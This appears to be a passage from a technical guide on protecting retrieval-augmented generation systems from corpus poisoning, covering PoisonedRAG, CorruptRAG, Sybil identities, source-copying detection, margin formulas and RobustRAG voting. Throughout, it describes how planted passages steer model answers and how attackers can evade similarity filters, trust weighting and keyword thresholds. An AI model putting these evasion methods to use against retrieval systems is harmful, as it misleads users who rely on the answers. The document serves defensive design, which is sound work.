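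Keeping the retriever secret hardly helps. In the Natural Questions test, letting the attacker know the retriever's parameters raised the poisoned share of the top five passages from 96% to 100%. Rewording the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matched the wording the attacker expected, lowered the share from 96% to 83%, which is still about four of the five passages.

### Attacks that need only one passage

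PoisonedRAG works best when the poisoned passages outnumber the others, which takes more work and is easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore designed CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, written to discredit the passages that contradict it. The retriever placed this text in the top five for 98% of the Natural Questions targets, and the attack succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on its version and on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answer. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text, succeeded in 52% to 69%.

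A plain vote can withstand one poisoned passage in five if the other four agree. CorruptRAG succeeds because the model reads all five passages together. If the model read each passage separately and the answers were put to a vote, the poisoned passage would count only once. A high success rate in a published attack is therefore not evidence that f is large. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted one CorruptRAG document for each of 921 questions and compared four system designs built on the same model. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against a system that put ten passages in one prompt, and 24.4% of the time against one that used a program to work through a much larger body of text on the topic.

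*ToxicRAG* also plants one document per question, presenting the false answer as a recent change in accepted knowledge. Its success rates range from 61% to 91% across three question sets and four small models. The highest rates come from the very small Natural Questions corpus, which had only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the index was poisoned. About 47% of the top five passages were also poisoned, though many had been written for other questions. With 9,139 clean passages from MS-MARCO, the poisoned share of the top five fell to 14% and the success rate to 61–63%.

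Poisoned documents aimed at other questions add no votes for the attacker's answer to this one, but they do displace clean passages from the retrieved set. The same could happen in a small company corpus if someone attacked many questions about one subject.

### A claim spread over several mild documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divides a false claim among five documents, each mild enough to seem harmless when read alone. It tests 108 combinations of question set, retriever, k, model and number of databases, and reports how much each factor changed the results, but not overall success rates. Raising k from two to five increased the chance of retrieving at least one poisoned passage by 14 percentage points and attack success by about 8 points. With the more direct attack in Pereira and colleagues' earlier study of influence factors, the same change raised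 the chance of retrieval by 9 points.

They also tested systems that search two copies of the same database. A clean second copy lowered the success of the mild attack by about 8 points. When the attacker had poisoned both copies, success was about 3 points higher than with a single poisoned database. A backup that copies from the main database will also copy any poisoned passages.

These models read all the retrieved passages together. Reading each passage separately might weaken the attack, since a passage that only hints at a false answer may not produce a vote, but it would still take up a place in the results. Suppose five mild passages enter the results for the Arden bridge and push out the five lowest-ranked clean ones. The five remaining clean passages give three votes for 1932 and one for 1923. If only two of the mild passages name 1923, the vote is tied at three each.

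### A minority of what?

A claim that a defence withstands "a minority of poisoned documents" is hard to judge without knowing whether its author counted documents or passages. Systems split pages into passages, so one planted page can supply several of the k retrieved passages. Many systems also let neighbouring passages overlap, so the same sentence can appear in two of them. If three of ten retrieved passages come from one planted page and the other seven come from seven different pages, the attacker controls one document in eight but three passages in ten.

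Passages that do not answer the question make a larger difference. Only seven of the ten Arden bridge passages name a year, and real results can be worse. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries and found that for most queries, fewer than three passages supported the right answer. If two clean passages answer correctly, a third does not answer, and two poisoned ones agree on a wrong answer, the vote is tied even though three of the five passages are clean.

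Researchers can miss this as well. Korn kept only questions whose top ten passages included at least one that the dataset marks as evidence, which was about a third of the 3,452 test questions. (Unmarked passages may also contain the answer.) One design in that study gives each passage to a separate agent, and Korn describes the contest as one agent with a poisoned document against nine with correct ones. But the selection guarantees only one correct document, and the other eight may contain nothing useful.

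Counting sources instead of passages can reverse the result. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the year the Arden bridge opened. Five give 1923: three poisoned passages from three websites with the same secret owner, and two clean passages taken from the same old guidebook. Four clean passages give 1932, but two of them are copies of one agency story. The last clean passage gives no year. Counting passages, 1923 wins five to four. Counting sources, 1932 wins three to two, provided the three websites are recognized as one source.

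| What gets one vote | Votes for 1932 | Votes for 1923 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage | 4 | 5 | 1923 |
| Each independent source, if the system knows that one owner runs the three websites | 3 | 2 | 1932 |
| Each independent source, if the system takes the three websites for separate sources | 3 | 4 | 1923 |

In principle, the system should count votes by independent source, so that an attacker with one source gets one vote however much they write. This is difficult because the system has to identify who owns each source.

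### Cheap identities

Some computer networks protect themselves by storing or computing everything several times, but this redundancy fails if one hostile participant can pose as many. Security researchers call this the Sybil problem. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such impersonation is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, for example that all participants have about the same resources.

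A fault bound is the number of bad identities a method can tolerate, so it protects against an attacker only if identities are hard to get. Each general in the Byzantine generals problem is a separate person, but one person may be able to produce ten web pages in an afternoon. If the bound tolerates four poisoned pages, that person can exceed it by publishing five.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes central certification as the only approach with the potential to eliminate such attacks completely. It requires someone to ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice means manual or in-person checks and a way to discover and revoke stolen identities. An employer already does much of this when it hires people and issues accounts, but nobody does it for the web.

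### Limiting each source to one vote

The simplest limit allows one vote per website. It stops an attacker who fills a single site with pages, but not one who registers five domains. It also gives a large shared platform such as Wikipedia or Reddit only one vote, even though thousands of independent authors write there.

A system can instead look for passages that seem to share an author. Removing exact duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG, because its texts were all worded differently. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested looser filters. For each question, they had a language model write six passages that support the same false answer in different words. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups.

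Filters that compare embeddings did better, but they also flagged honest passages:

| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Ten passages make 45 pairs. If all ten were honest and on the same topic, the 0.90 filter would wrongly flag about five pairs and the 0.95 filter about one. The middle setting looks usable, but it misses one attack in seven, and an attacker who knew the threshold could keep rewording the passages until their similarity fell below it.

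Rewording the poisoned passages also made them more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B six poisoned passages, along with two that supported the right answer and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer to 22.8% of the questions when the poisoned passages differed in wording, and to 4.0% when they were near-identical.

### Provenance lists and write controls

A system can also decide in advance which sources' passages to count in the vote. There is little research on this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting the knowledge base or tracing harm back to it.

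*TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives each document a trust score that depends most on its source. Curated sources get 1.0 for provenance, unknown sources 0.5 and known poisoned sources 0.1. The poisoned sources were labelled before the experiments, so the results show how much a correct list of poisoned sources would help, but not how to compile one. A real attacker would use an unknown source or a stolen account at a trusted one.

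Fixed collections are easier to protect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system for construction regulations that keeps a list of approved documents, each identified by a hash, a short code computed from the document's text that changes if the text does. The filter based on this list was the most effective layer of the defence and kept every poisoned passage out of the prompt, even though it did not check whether passages were true.

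Some attacks still succeeded because the filter did not cover everything that LightRAG adds to the prompt. LightRAG also builds a graph of the people, rules and objects that its documents mention, and it adds short descriptions from that graph. In a test with a new amendment that was missing from the list, the amendment's wording reached the prompt through the graph in 14 of 16 cases. An estimate of f therefore has to include every route by which text can reach the model. An approval list also treats a poisoned new document the same as a genuine new amendment, which users may need. Somebody has to check new documents before they join the list, so f also depends on how often that person makes mistakes.

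Write controls work in the same way but apply to authors. They fail when an attacker steals an account or already works for the organisation, or when a program copies outside text, such as customer emails and supplier manuals, into the corpus. On a public wiki they are loose by design. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An attacker can choose to edit the articles that matter for the question, so f can exceed 6.5% of k.

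### Search rank and longer lists of results

Rank is a poor guide to whether a passage is trustworthy, because attackers try to make their passages match the question closely. *TriShieldRAG* gives relevance the smallest weight in its score for that reason. In the *CiteShade* test, the malicious document ranked first for 44% of the questions. A web search engine also considers a site's links and reputation, which are harder to fake than relevance, but companies already pay for better positions in search results. A rule that gives higher-ranked passages more weight has to allow for attackers reaching the top ranks.

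Retrieving more passages helps if the attacker has planted only a few and the additional passages answer the question. With five planted texts, raising k from five to 50 reduces the poisoned share from nearly all to about a tenth. Zou and colleagues still measured a 41% attack success rate on HotpotQA at k = 50, with all the passages in one prompt. A plain vote should do better, since six votes for the right answer would beat the five poisoned ones. But if only one in ten of the 45 clean passages gives the right answer, it gets only four or five votes and loses or ties. The attacker can also plant more texts.

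The quality of the poisoned text also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct text to the prompt, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. Extra unpoisoned passages help more when the system counts each one as a vote than when it only adds them to the prompt.

### When few honest pages exist

None of these remedies helps when nobody has written an honest page on the topic. No other page competed with Germain's on hot-dog-eating journalists, so one poisoned passage (f = 1) was enough.

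Propaganda can benefit from the same kind of gap, because reputable outlets often ignore an obscure false story. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of test answers. A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* disputed the scale of the problem. Across four chatbots, it found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mainly where reliable coverage was scarce. Much of the difference may come from the questions used, since NewsGuard asked about false stories the network was known to have spread.

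For a builder, the later study's explanation matters more than either percentage. If the network succeeds mainly where there is little else to find, its millions of articles are a serious threat on obscure questions but only a small one on well-covered questions. An average over all questions would hide this difference. A builder should count the honest answers for each type of question and have the system decline to answer when there are too few to outvote the f poisoned passages.

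### A procedure for setting f

The estimate needs two numbers. Let a be the number of separate identities an attacker could control, and c the largest number of passages that the system accepts from one identity for one question. Then

$$f \leq \min(k,\ a \times c).$$

An identity may be an employee account, a wiki article or a publisher, as long as the system can enforce the limit c. If either a or c has no limit, the only safe assumption is f = k, and no vote can protect the answer. The builder can check the estimate by planting harmless test passages in a copy of the index, asking the target questions in several wordings and counting how many are retrieved. This test can show that the estimate is too low, but it can't prove the estimate is high enough, since a real attacker may write better passages.

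In a closed company corpus, the natural identity is the employee account. The system should accept one passage per author for each question and treat every automatic import as coming from an outsider. If the company wants to withstand two stolen accounts or two colluding employees, then with c = 1, f is 2. A vote over ten passages can then tolerate up to five that give no answer, provided the remaining clean ones agree. The builder should assume what Arzanipour and colleagues call an aware insider, who knows both the model's internals and the data. This assumption changes f very little, since attackers who knew nothing about the retriever did almost as well. An administrator who can change author names can create any number of identities, so the company has to guard against that person with audits and divided permissions instead of a vote.

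Wiki accounts are usually free, so it is better to count articles than accounts. The system can accept one passage per article and index only edits that have survived for some days. The builder then uses the wiki's record of how long bad edits last to estimate how many relevant articles an attacker could change without anyone noticing in that time. For a famous bridge with many watchful editors, one or two may be reasonable. For the Arden bridge, which perhaps three articles mention, the prudent estimate is all three. If new articles are indexed without review, the attacker can keep creating them, and accepting one passage per article no longer limits how many passages the attacker controls.

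On the open web, there is no natural limit on a. One option is to let only listed publishers vote, which turns the problem into that of a closed corpus. Then f is the number of listed publishers that an attacker could deceive, bribe or hack at the same time. Other pages can still supply leads.

If the system has to accept votes from anyone, the builder can calculate from the vote how many pages an attack would need. In the Arden bridge example, three planted pages that give 1923 are enough to win, while two lose by five votes to four. The answer is safe only from people who cannot get three pages into the top ten. That may be enough protection for a question about an old bridge, where nobody has much to gain, but far too little for a question about which medicine to buy.

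## Estimate how far clean passages agree on the right answer

An estimate of f gives the number of votes an attacker can cast. To change the result, the attacker only needs enough votes to make up the right answer's lead among the clean passages. A builder can measure that lead and turn it into a limit on f.

### The margin formula

Let p be the share of clean passages that give the right answer and w the share that give the commonest wrong one. The margin D is the difference, p − w. The k retrieved passages include k − f clean ones, so the right answer gets p(k − f) votes. An attacker who simply wants the system to be wrong does best to back the wrong answer that already has the most support, which then gets w(k − f) + f votes. The right answer therefore wins only while

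$$(k-f)D > f, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{f}{k} < \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

If every clean passage gives the right answer, D is 1 and the limit is one half, which is the usual honest-majority condition. In the Arden bridge example, five of the ten clean passages give 1932 and two give 1923, so D is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The limit falls to about 0.23, so the vote can tolerate two poisoned passages out of ten instead of four.

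| Margin D | Limit on f/k | Largest f at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The formula assumes that poisoned passages displace clean ones evenly, so that p and w stay the same among those that remain. In practice, the ranking determines which clean passages they displace. If they push out only correct ones, each poisoned passage removes a vote for the right answer and adds one for the wrong answer, so the limit falls to D/2. With two poisoned passages, the wrong answer would then beat 1932 by four votes to three. If they push out only passages that give no answer, as the first two do in the ranking given for the bridge, the limit rises to D. A builder who does not know which passages an attacker would displace should use D/2.

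An attacker who wants one particular answer may have a harder task. If no clean passage gives that answer, the poisoned passages alone have to outvote the right answer, and the limit becomes p/(1 + p). For the bridge this is one third, so three poisoned passages that all say 1940 would still lose.

### How often search results contain the answer

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, some on biomedical or little-known subjects. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. The average p was therefore about 0.3, and D could average no more than that, even if no clean passage gave a wrong answer. With D = 0.3, a vote over ten passages can tolerate two poisoned ones if they displace clean passages evenly, and one in the worst case. The later check by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this.

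The average margin can also be misleading. If half of the questions have a margin of 0.6 and the other half have a margin of 0, the average is 0.3, but a single poisoned passage can decide any question in the second half.

The *Astute RAG* experiment suggests that these weak questions mostly lack relevant passages and do not attract many false ones. It compared models' answers from memory with their answers after reading the search results. The two disagreed much less often when none of the ten passages contained the right answer than when one of them did, which the paper attributes to irrelevant passages. This does little harm without an attacker, because the system can say that it found nothing, but a planted page may be the only passage that answers the question.

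### Questions with several right answers

A margin can also be small because the question is ambiguous. The answer to "When was Michael Jordan born?" is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor Michael I. Jordan. If half of the clean passages are about each man, the two years tie and one poisoned passage can decide the vote, even though every clean passage is correct.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test set of 500 questions of this kind with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. One to three documents support each valid answer. Each question also comes with up to two documents that give a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. A false answer can therefore have two supporting documents when a valid one has only one, and a plain vote would then favor the false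 answer.

The same paper proposed MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of a language model. An aggregator summarises the copies' answers, and the copies may then revise them, for up to three rounds. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. MADAM-RAG's best score was 34.4%, compared with 32.6% when the same model read all the documents in one prompt. In another test, each question had two valid answers, each supported by one document. Adding false documents cut the single-prompt system's accuracy by 46%. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but stayed ahead.

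Discussion weakens security because a poisoned document affects only the copy that reads it in the first round, but in later rounds every copy reads a summary that may repeat its claims. A system could instead group the passages by meaning and hold a separate vote in each group. The clean passages in each group would then agree much better, but the groups would be smaller, so an attacker would need fewer passages to control one.

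### Why many sources may be worth only a few

The classic argument for retrieving more passages to make the vote more reliable is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each voter is right with the same probability q, independently of the others. If q is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. With q = 0.6, that chance is 65% for three voters, 73% for nine and about 98% for 101. If q is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

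With more than two possible answers, a vote can still pick the right one when voters are much less accurate. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, prove that the most popular answer is the most likely to be true if the sources are independent, equally accurate and more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. With nine equally likely wrong answers, each source needs to be right only slightly more than 10% of the time. Their basic result assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, but real mistakes often are not. For example, both of the wrong passages about the Arden bridge give 1923. The margin formula therefore subtracts the share of the most common wrong answer.

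Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that with probability r all the sources repeat a single report, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two of them is then r. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.3, a majority of nine sources is right 69% of the time instead of 73%. Adding more sources cannot raise this above 88%, because 30% of the time they all repeat one report, which is right 60% of the time.

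The formula for the effective number of sources, which Shao and colleagues cite for numerical estimates, has a similar ceiling. If n estimates each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}.$$

The mean of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n, so the n correlated estimates carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to about 3.3. The equivalent number can't exceed 1/r, however many sources there are.

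People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers who had several programs vote relied on the idea that independently written programs fail independently, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of it. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independence would predict. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers went wrong in the same places. Similarly, if a bridge carried traffic for months before its official opening, people writing about it separately can give the same wrong opening date.

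### Sources that copy one another

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) measured how well voting works on data that people expect to be reliable. They collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011 and for 1,200 flights from 38 websites in December 2011. They checked a sample of the flights against the airlines' sites and a sample of the stocks against a vote among five leading financial sites. The most common value was right for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items.

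The flight result is surprisingly poor. About 12 sites reported each item, and the sites were right 80% of the time on average. If 12 independent sources were each that accurate, a majority would be right on about 98% of items. Copying explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared data, including a group of four whose data was only 53% accurate. When they kept one site from each group, the accuracy of the vote rose to 92.7%. For stocks, where the largest group of copies had fairly accurate data, the same step raised the vote's accuracy only to 92.3%.

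Even a majority could be unreliable. When 50% to 60% of the sources supported the winning value for a flight, it was right only half the time. When more than half of the sources agreed on a stock value, it was right 98% of the time. A builder therefore cannot measure the margin on one subject and assume that the same level of agreement is as reliable on another.

Li and colleagues detected copying from signs such as partner logos and identical page layouts. Dong and colleagues inferred it from the answers. Two careful sources will often give the same true answer, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake unless one copied the other. If each source is wrong with probability ε and the m possible wrong answers are equally likely, two independent sources give the same true answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false one with probability ε²/m.

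In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and m = 100, and assumed that a copier copies 80% of its answers. The probabilities for one shared answer are then as follows:

| What two sources share | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 |

A shared false answer multiplies the odds that one source copied another by 400, compared with only 1.2 for a shared true answer. The program starts with no information about which answers are false, so it takes a vote, estimates which sources copied from which, gives copied answers less weight, and repeats these steps until the result stops changing.

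The real data came from 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books. Dong and colleagues checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote found the correct list of authors for 71% of these books. Discounting copied listings raised this to 83%, and the full method, which also estimates each shop's accuracy and allows for similar spellings, reached 89%.

Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers who join a set of 25 sources to change a true answer. A thousand attackers failed when they copied everything from one leader, but six succeeded when they copied only half of their other answers and filled in the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when their leader was accurate about everything except the target. The attack may be even easier in retrieval, because a page written for one question has no other answers to compare. The method is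 better suited to a fixed list of publishers that cover many of the same facts than to stray web pages.

### One model reads every passage

Even if the passages are independent, the answers drawn from them may not be, because the same model reads them all. If the model mistakes the year a bridge was completed for the year it opened, it can make the same error with every passage that mentions both. The margin should therefore describe the answers the model extracts, not those a careful human reader would find.

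The model may also answer from memory when a passage is irrelevant. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 8B to use only the text provided and to say "I don't know" if it lacked the answer. Given irrelevant documents, the model said "I don't know" 51% of the time, gave the right answer 26% of the time, and made something up 23% of the time. A second program that checked each answer against the document raised the rate of "I don't know" to 91%. Without such a check, several of the votes from seven irrelevant passages might come from the model's memory.

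The model's memory can still be useful, since the attacker cannot plant documents in it after training. In *Astute RAG*, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from memory conflicted with the retrieved evidence, the answer from memory was right 47% of the time. But that answer should get at most one vote, rather than one for each irrelevant passage.

Using a different model for each passage would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The models answered without retrieved passages, so the 60% figure does not measure how often they would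 misread the same text. It does suggest that a second model, or a panel of models, is a less independent check than it appears.

### Honest disagreement can look like an attack

Disagreement among clean passages also makes poisoned ones harder to identify. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in distributed learning. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers a machine whose update differs sharply from the rest. The server cannot distinguish a malicious machine from one that holds unusual data.

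They turn this into a lower bound. Let δ be the share of malicious workers, and let ζ² limit the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. For any training method, there are cases in which the remaining error, measured by the squared size of the gradient, is at least of the order

$$\delta\zeta^2.$$

Longer training does not remove the error. The bound disappears only if there are no malicious workers or the honest workers all agree.

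Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues had 20 honest workers train a model to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. When the workers held different kinds of data, simple averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the geometric median 82.6%. The robust rules favoured what most workers had in common and gave too little weight to the rare digits.

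In a second experiment, five of 25 workers were malicious and only copied the updates of one honest worker. Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while averaging kept 92.7%. No filter could recognise the attackers by their updates, because an honest worker had sent the same ones. Someone who plants passages dating the Arden bridge to 1923 exploits the same weakness, since honest authors have already made that mistake.

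Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule, so that the inputs differ less. With groups of two, Krum's accuracy under the copying attack rose from 37.3% to 53.2%. But *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing can multiply the attackers' share by the group size, and that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all. Reading passages in pairs has the same drawback.

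Karimireddy and colleagues also show that training can escape the lower bound when a single model fits every honest worker's data, because the honest updates then become more similar during training. The closest equivalent in retrieval is a question precise enough that all clean passages should give the same answer, such as one that specifies which Michael Jordan is meant.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Mu's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested robust rules in a retrieval system where honest participants differ by design. In federated RAG, organisations keep their documents to themselves, and a central server uses a profile of each collection to decide where to send a question. The thesis simulated 20 such organisations, one of which forged its profile to attract physics questions. It applied the robust rules to these profiles, not to the passages.

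When each honest organisation specialised in one subject, the forger ranked first for 29.8% of the physics questions without any defence. Krum made no difference, while the median raised the rate to 32.2% and the trimmed mean to 31.8%. Mu used the median and trimmed mean to pull extreme values in each profile towards the middle. Specialists have more extreme values, so these rules altered honest profiles more than the forged one. When the honest organisations all had similar, mixed collections, Krum cut the rate from 80.5% to zero, but the forger could evade it by mixing enough general material into the false profile.

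Mu proposes checking what each organisation returns and sending fewer questions to those whose documents do not match the question. With specialist organisations, this cut the overall rate to 3.2%, and the rate after the first 50 questions to zero. But the forger in this test had no physics documents to return. An attacker with well-written but false physics documents would pass, because the check measures relevance, not truth.

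### Giving reliable sources more votes

If some sources are usually right, giving them more weight could increase the margin. RA-RAG, proposed by Hwang and colleagues, estimates each source's reliability from its agreement with the others, without human labels. It first gives all N sources equal weight and has them vote on the answers to a set of test questions. It treats the winning answers as true and calculates the share ŵ of each source's answers that match them. The source's new weight is Nŵ − 1, and the system repeats the vote until the weights settle. To answer a user's question, it queries sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote.

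In one experiment with nine simulated sources, the reliable ones were right 90% of the time and the adversaries 10%. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Adversaries among nine sources | Plain vote correct | RA-RAG correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG seems to cope even with a hostile majority, but the adversaries did not coordinate. Each gave the right answer 10% of the time and otherwise picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so it was equally likely to give any of the ten. The two reliable sources therefore agreed with each other much more often than the seven adversaries did.

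Attackers who cooperate would reverse the result. Suppose five of the nine sources always give the same wrong answers to the test questions and the other four always answer correctly. The first vote accepts the wrong answers, so each attacker gets a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8 and each honest source gets −1, which strengthens the attack. Copying can cause similar trouble without malice. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, Dong and colleagues found that methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote.

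RA-RAG did better on real claims. It used Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by one social media account, and its reliability estimates for all three were within 0.08 of the values from fact-checks. The politicians' claims had received wide coverage, and the system judged at least 93% of them correctly. It judged only 79.5% of the account's posts correctly, because few other sources covered such recent news. Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised subjects also have less coverage to check claims against.

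A builder can prevent the circular result by measuring reliability on questions whose answers people have verified. An attacker would then have to be accurate on those questions to gain any weight, which is still possible. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might hack a trusted account and suddenly publish falsehoods through it. With weighted votes, f should represent the attacker's total weight, since taking over one trusted source may give an attacker more influence than planting several unknown ones.

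### Measuring the margin and the correlation

To estimate D, a builder needs a sample of the questions users ask, with right answers from outside the collection. Li and colleagues took theirs from the airlines' sites, and Dong and colleagues used book covers. For each question, the system should retrieve k passages from a copy of the collection that is as free of poisoned documents as possible, and the model should answer from each passage separately. D is then the number of passages that give the right answer minus the number that give the most common wrong answer, divided by k. Passages that give no answer still count toward k.

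The builder can then compare each question's margin with the expected attack. The right answer survives f poisoned passages if D is greater than f/(k − f). With ten passages, D must exceed 0.11 for one poisoned passage, 0.25 for two, 0.43 for three and 0.67 for four. The share of questions above the threshold estimates a plain vote's accuracy under attack. With 400 questions, the margin of error on that share is about five percentage points.

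The builder can simulate displacement instead of assuming it is even. For each question, the builder removes the f lowest-ranked passages, adds f votes for the most common wrong answer and recounts the votes. Results for each type of question are more useful than one overall figure, because an attacker can target the type with the smallest margins.

For the correlation, the builder looks at pairs of passages that both answer the same question. Let q be the share of their answers that are right and b the share of pairs in which both are right. Then

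$$r = \frac{b-q^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

If 80% of the answers are right and both answers are right in 70% of pairs, r is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.16, or about 0.38. Ten answers are then worth only about 2.3 independent ones. Copying, mistakes that authors make separately, the model's misreadings, and differences in question difficulty all contribute to r. Removing known copies and measuring again shows how much is due to copying, and having a person answer from some of the same passages shows how much is due to the model.

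The margin formula does not need a separate correction for r, because errors that passages share already lower D on the questions they affect. The correlation is useful for deciding whether to retrieve more passages. If k passages answer each question, the share of right answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}}.$$

With q = 0.8 and ten independent answers, this is 0.13. With r = 0.38 it is 0.26, so many more questions have small or negative margins. Raising k to 100 only lowers it to 0.25, so a builder who finds a correlation that high will gain more from adding different kinds of sources than from retrieving more passages of the same kind.

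## Vote on answers drawn from each passage separately

A builder measures the margin by having the model answer from each passage separately. RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, does much the same and adds a fixed rule for combining the answers.

### How isolation limits a passage to one vote

RobustRAG splits the k passages, in order of rank, into groups of ω, which gives k/ω groups, rounded up. In most of the tests ω is 1, so every passage forms its own group. The system calls the model once per group, with the question, the group's text and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the text contains nothing relevant.

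Each call includes only one group's text, so an attacker who controls f passages controls at most f answers. Xiang and colleagues repeated the malicious content ten times within one passage in their attacks on short-answer questions, and the passage still produced only one answer.

A builder can lose this protection by accident. If all ten calls share one conversation, or if the model carries notes from one passage to the next, a poisoned passage can affect every later answer. The calls have to be independent, and the rule that combines their results has to cap the weight of each result.

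### Counting choices, keywords and probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a plain majority vote. Each answer counts as a vote for one of the listed options, except "no information found", which counts for none.

Free text is harder to count because the same answer can come in different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords. A program picks out the informative words in each answer, such as nouns, names and numbers, along with phrases made of neighbouring ones. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, even if the answer repeats it. The program keeps the keywords whose count is at least

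$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the builder chooses α and β. Finally, the model answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone, listed alphabetically, without seeing any passage. When many passages answer, β sets the threshold. When few do, αn lowers it so that the filter does not remove everything.

The model makes the final choice, rather than a vote. In the Arden bridge example, seven passages name a year, so n is 7. With the usual settings for short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the threshold is 1.4. Both 1932, with five votes, and 1923, with two, pass it. The model then has to choose between the two years without the vote counts. Raising α to 0.3, as Xiang and colleagues did in one experiment, raises the threshold to 2.1 and removes 1923.

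The usual settings have two other weaknesses. If five or fewer passages answer, αn is at most 1, so every keyword is kept, including one that appears only in a poisoned answer. And because the threshold never rises above 3, a keyword that three poisoned passages agree on is always kept. A builder who expects three poisoned passages needs a higher β. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, higher thresholds protected better against several poisoned passages but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

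The third rule builds the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and at each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, leaves out passages for which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know", and adds up the probabilities from the remaining passages. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

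No probability exceeds 1, so a poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. The method suits long answers, where a list of keywords would lose most of the content. But it needs access to the model's probabilities. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because its API would have required a separate call for each passage at every token of the answer.

### What the certificate proves

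For some test questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays right whatever text an attacker puts in f passages. They call this certification. They can do it by counting votes, without checking every text an attacker might write, because each passage gets only one vote.

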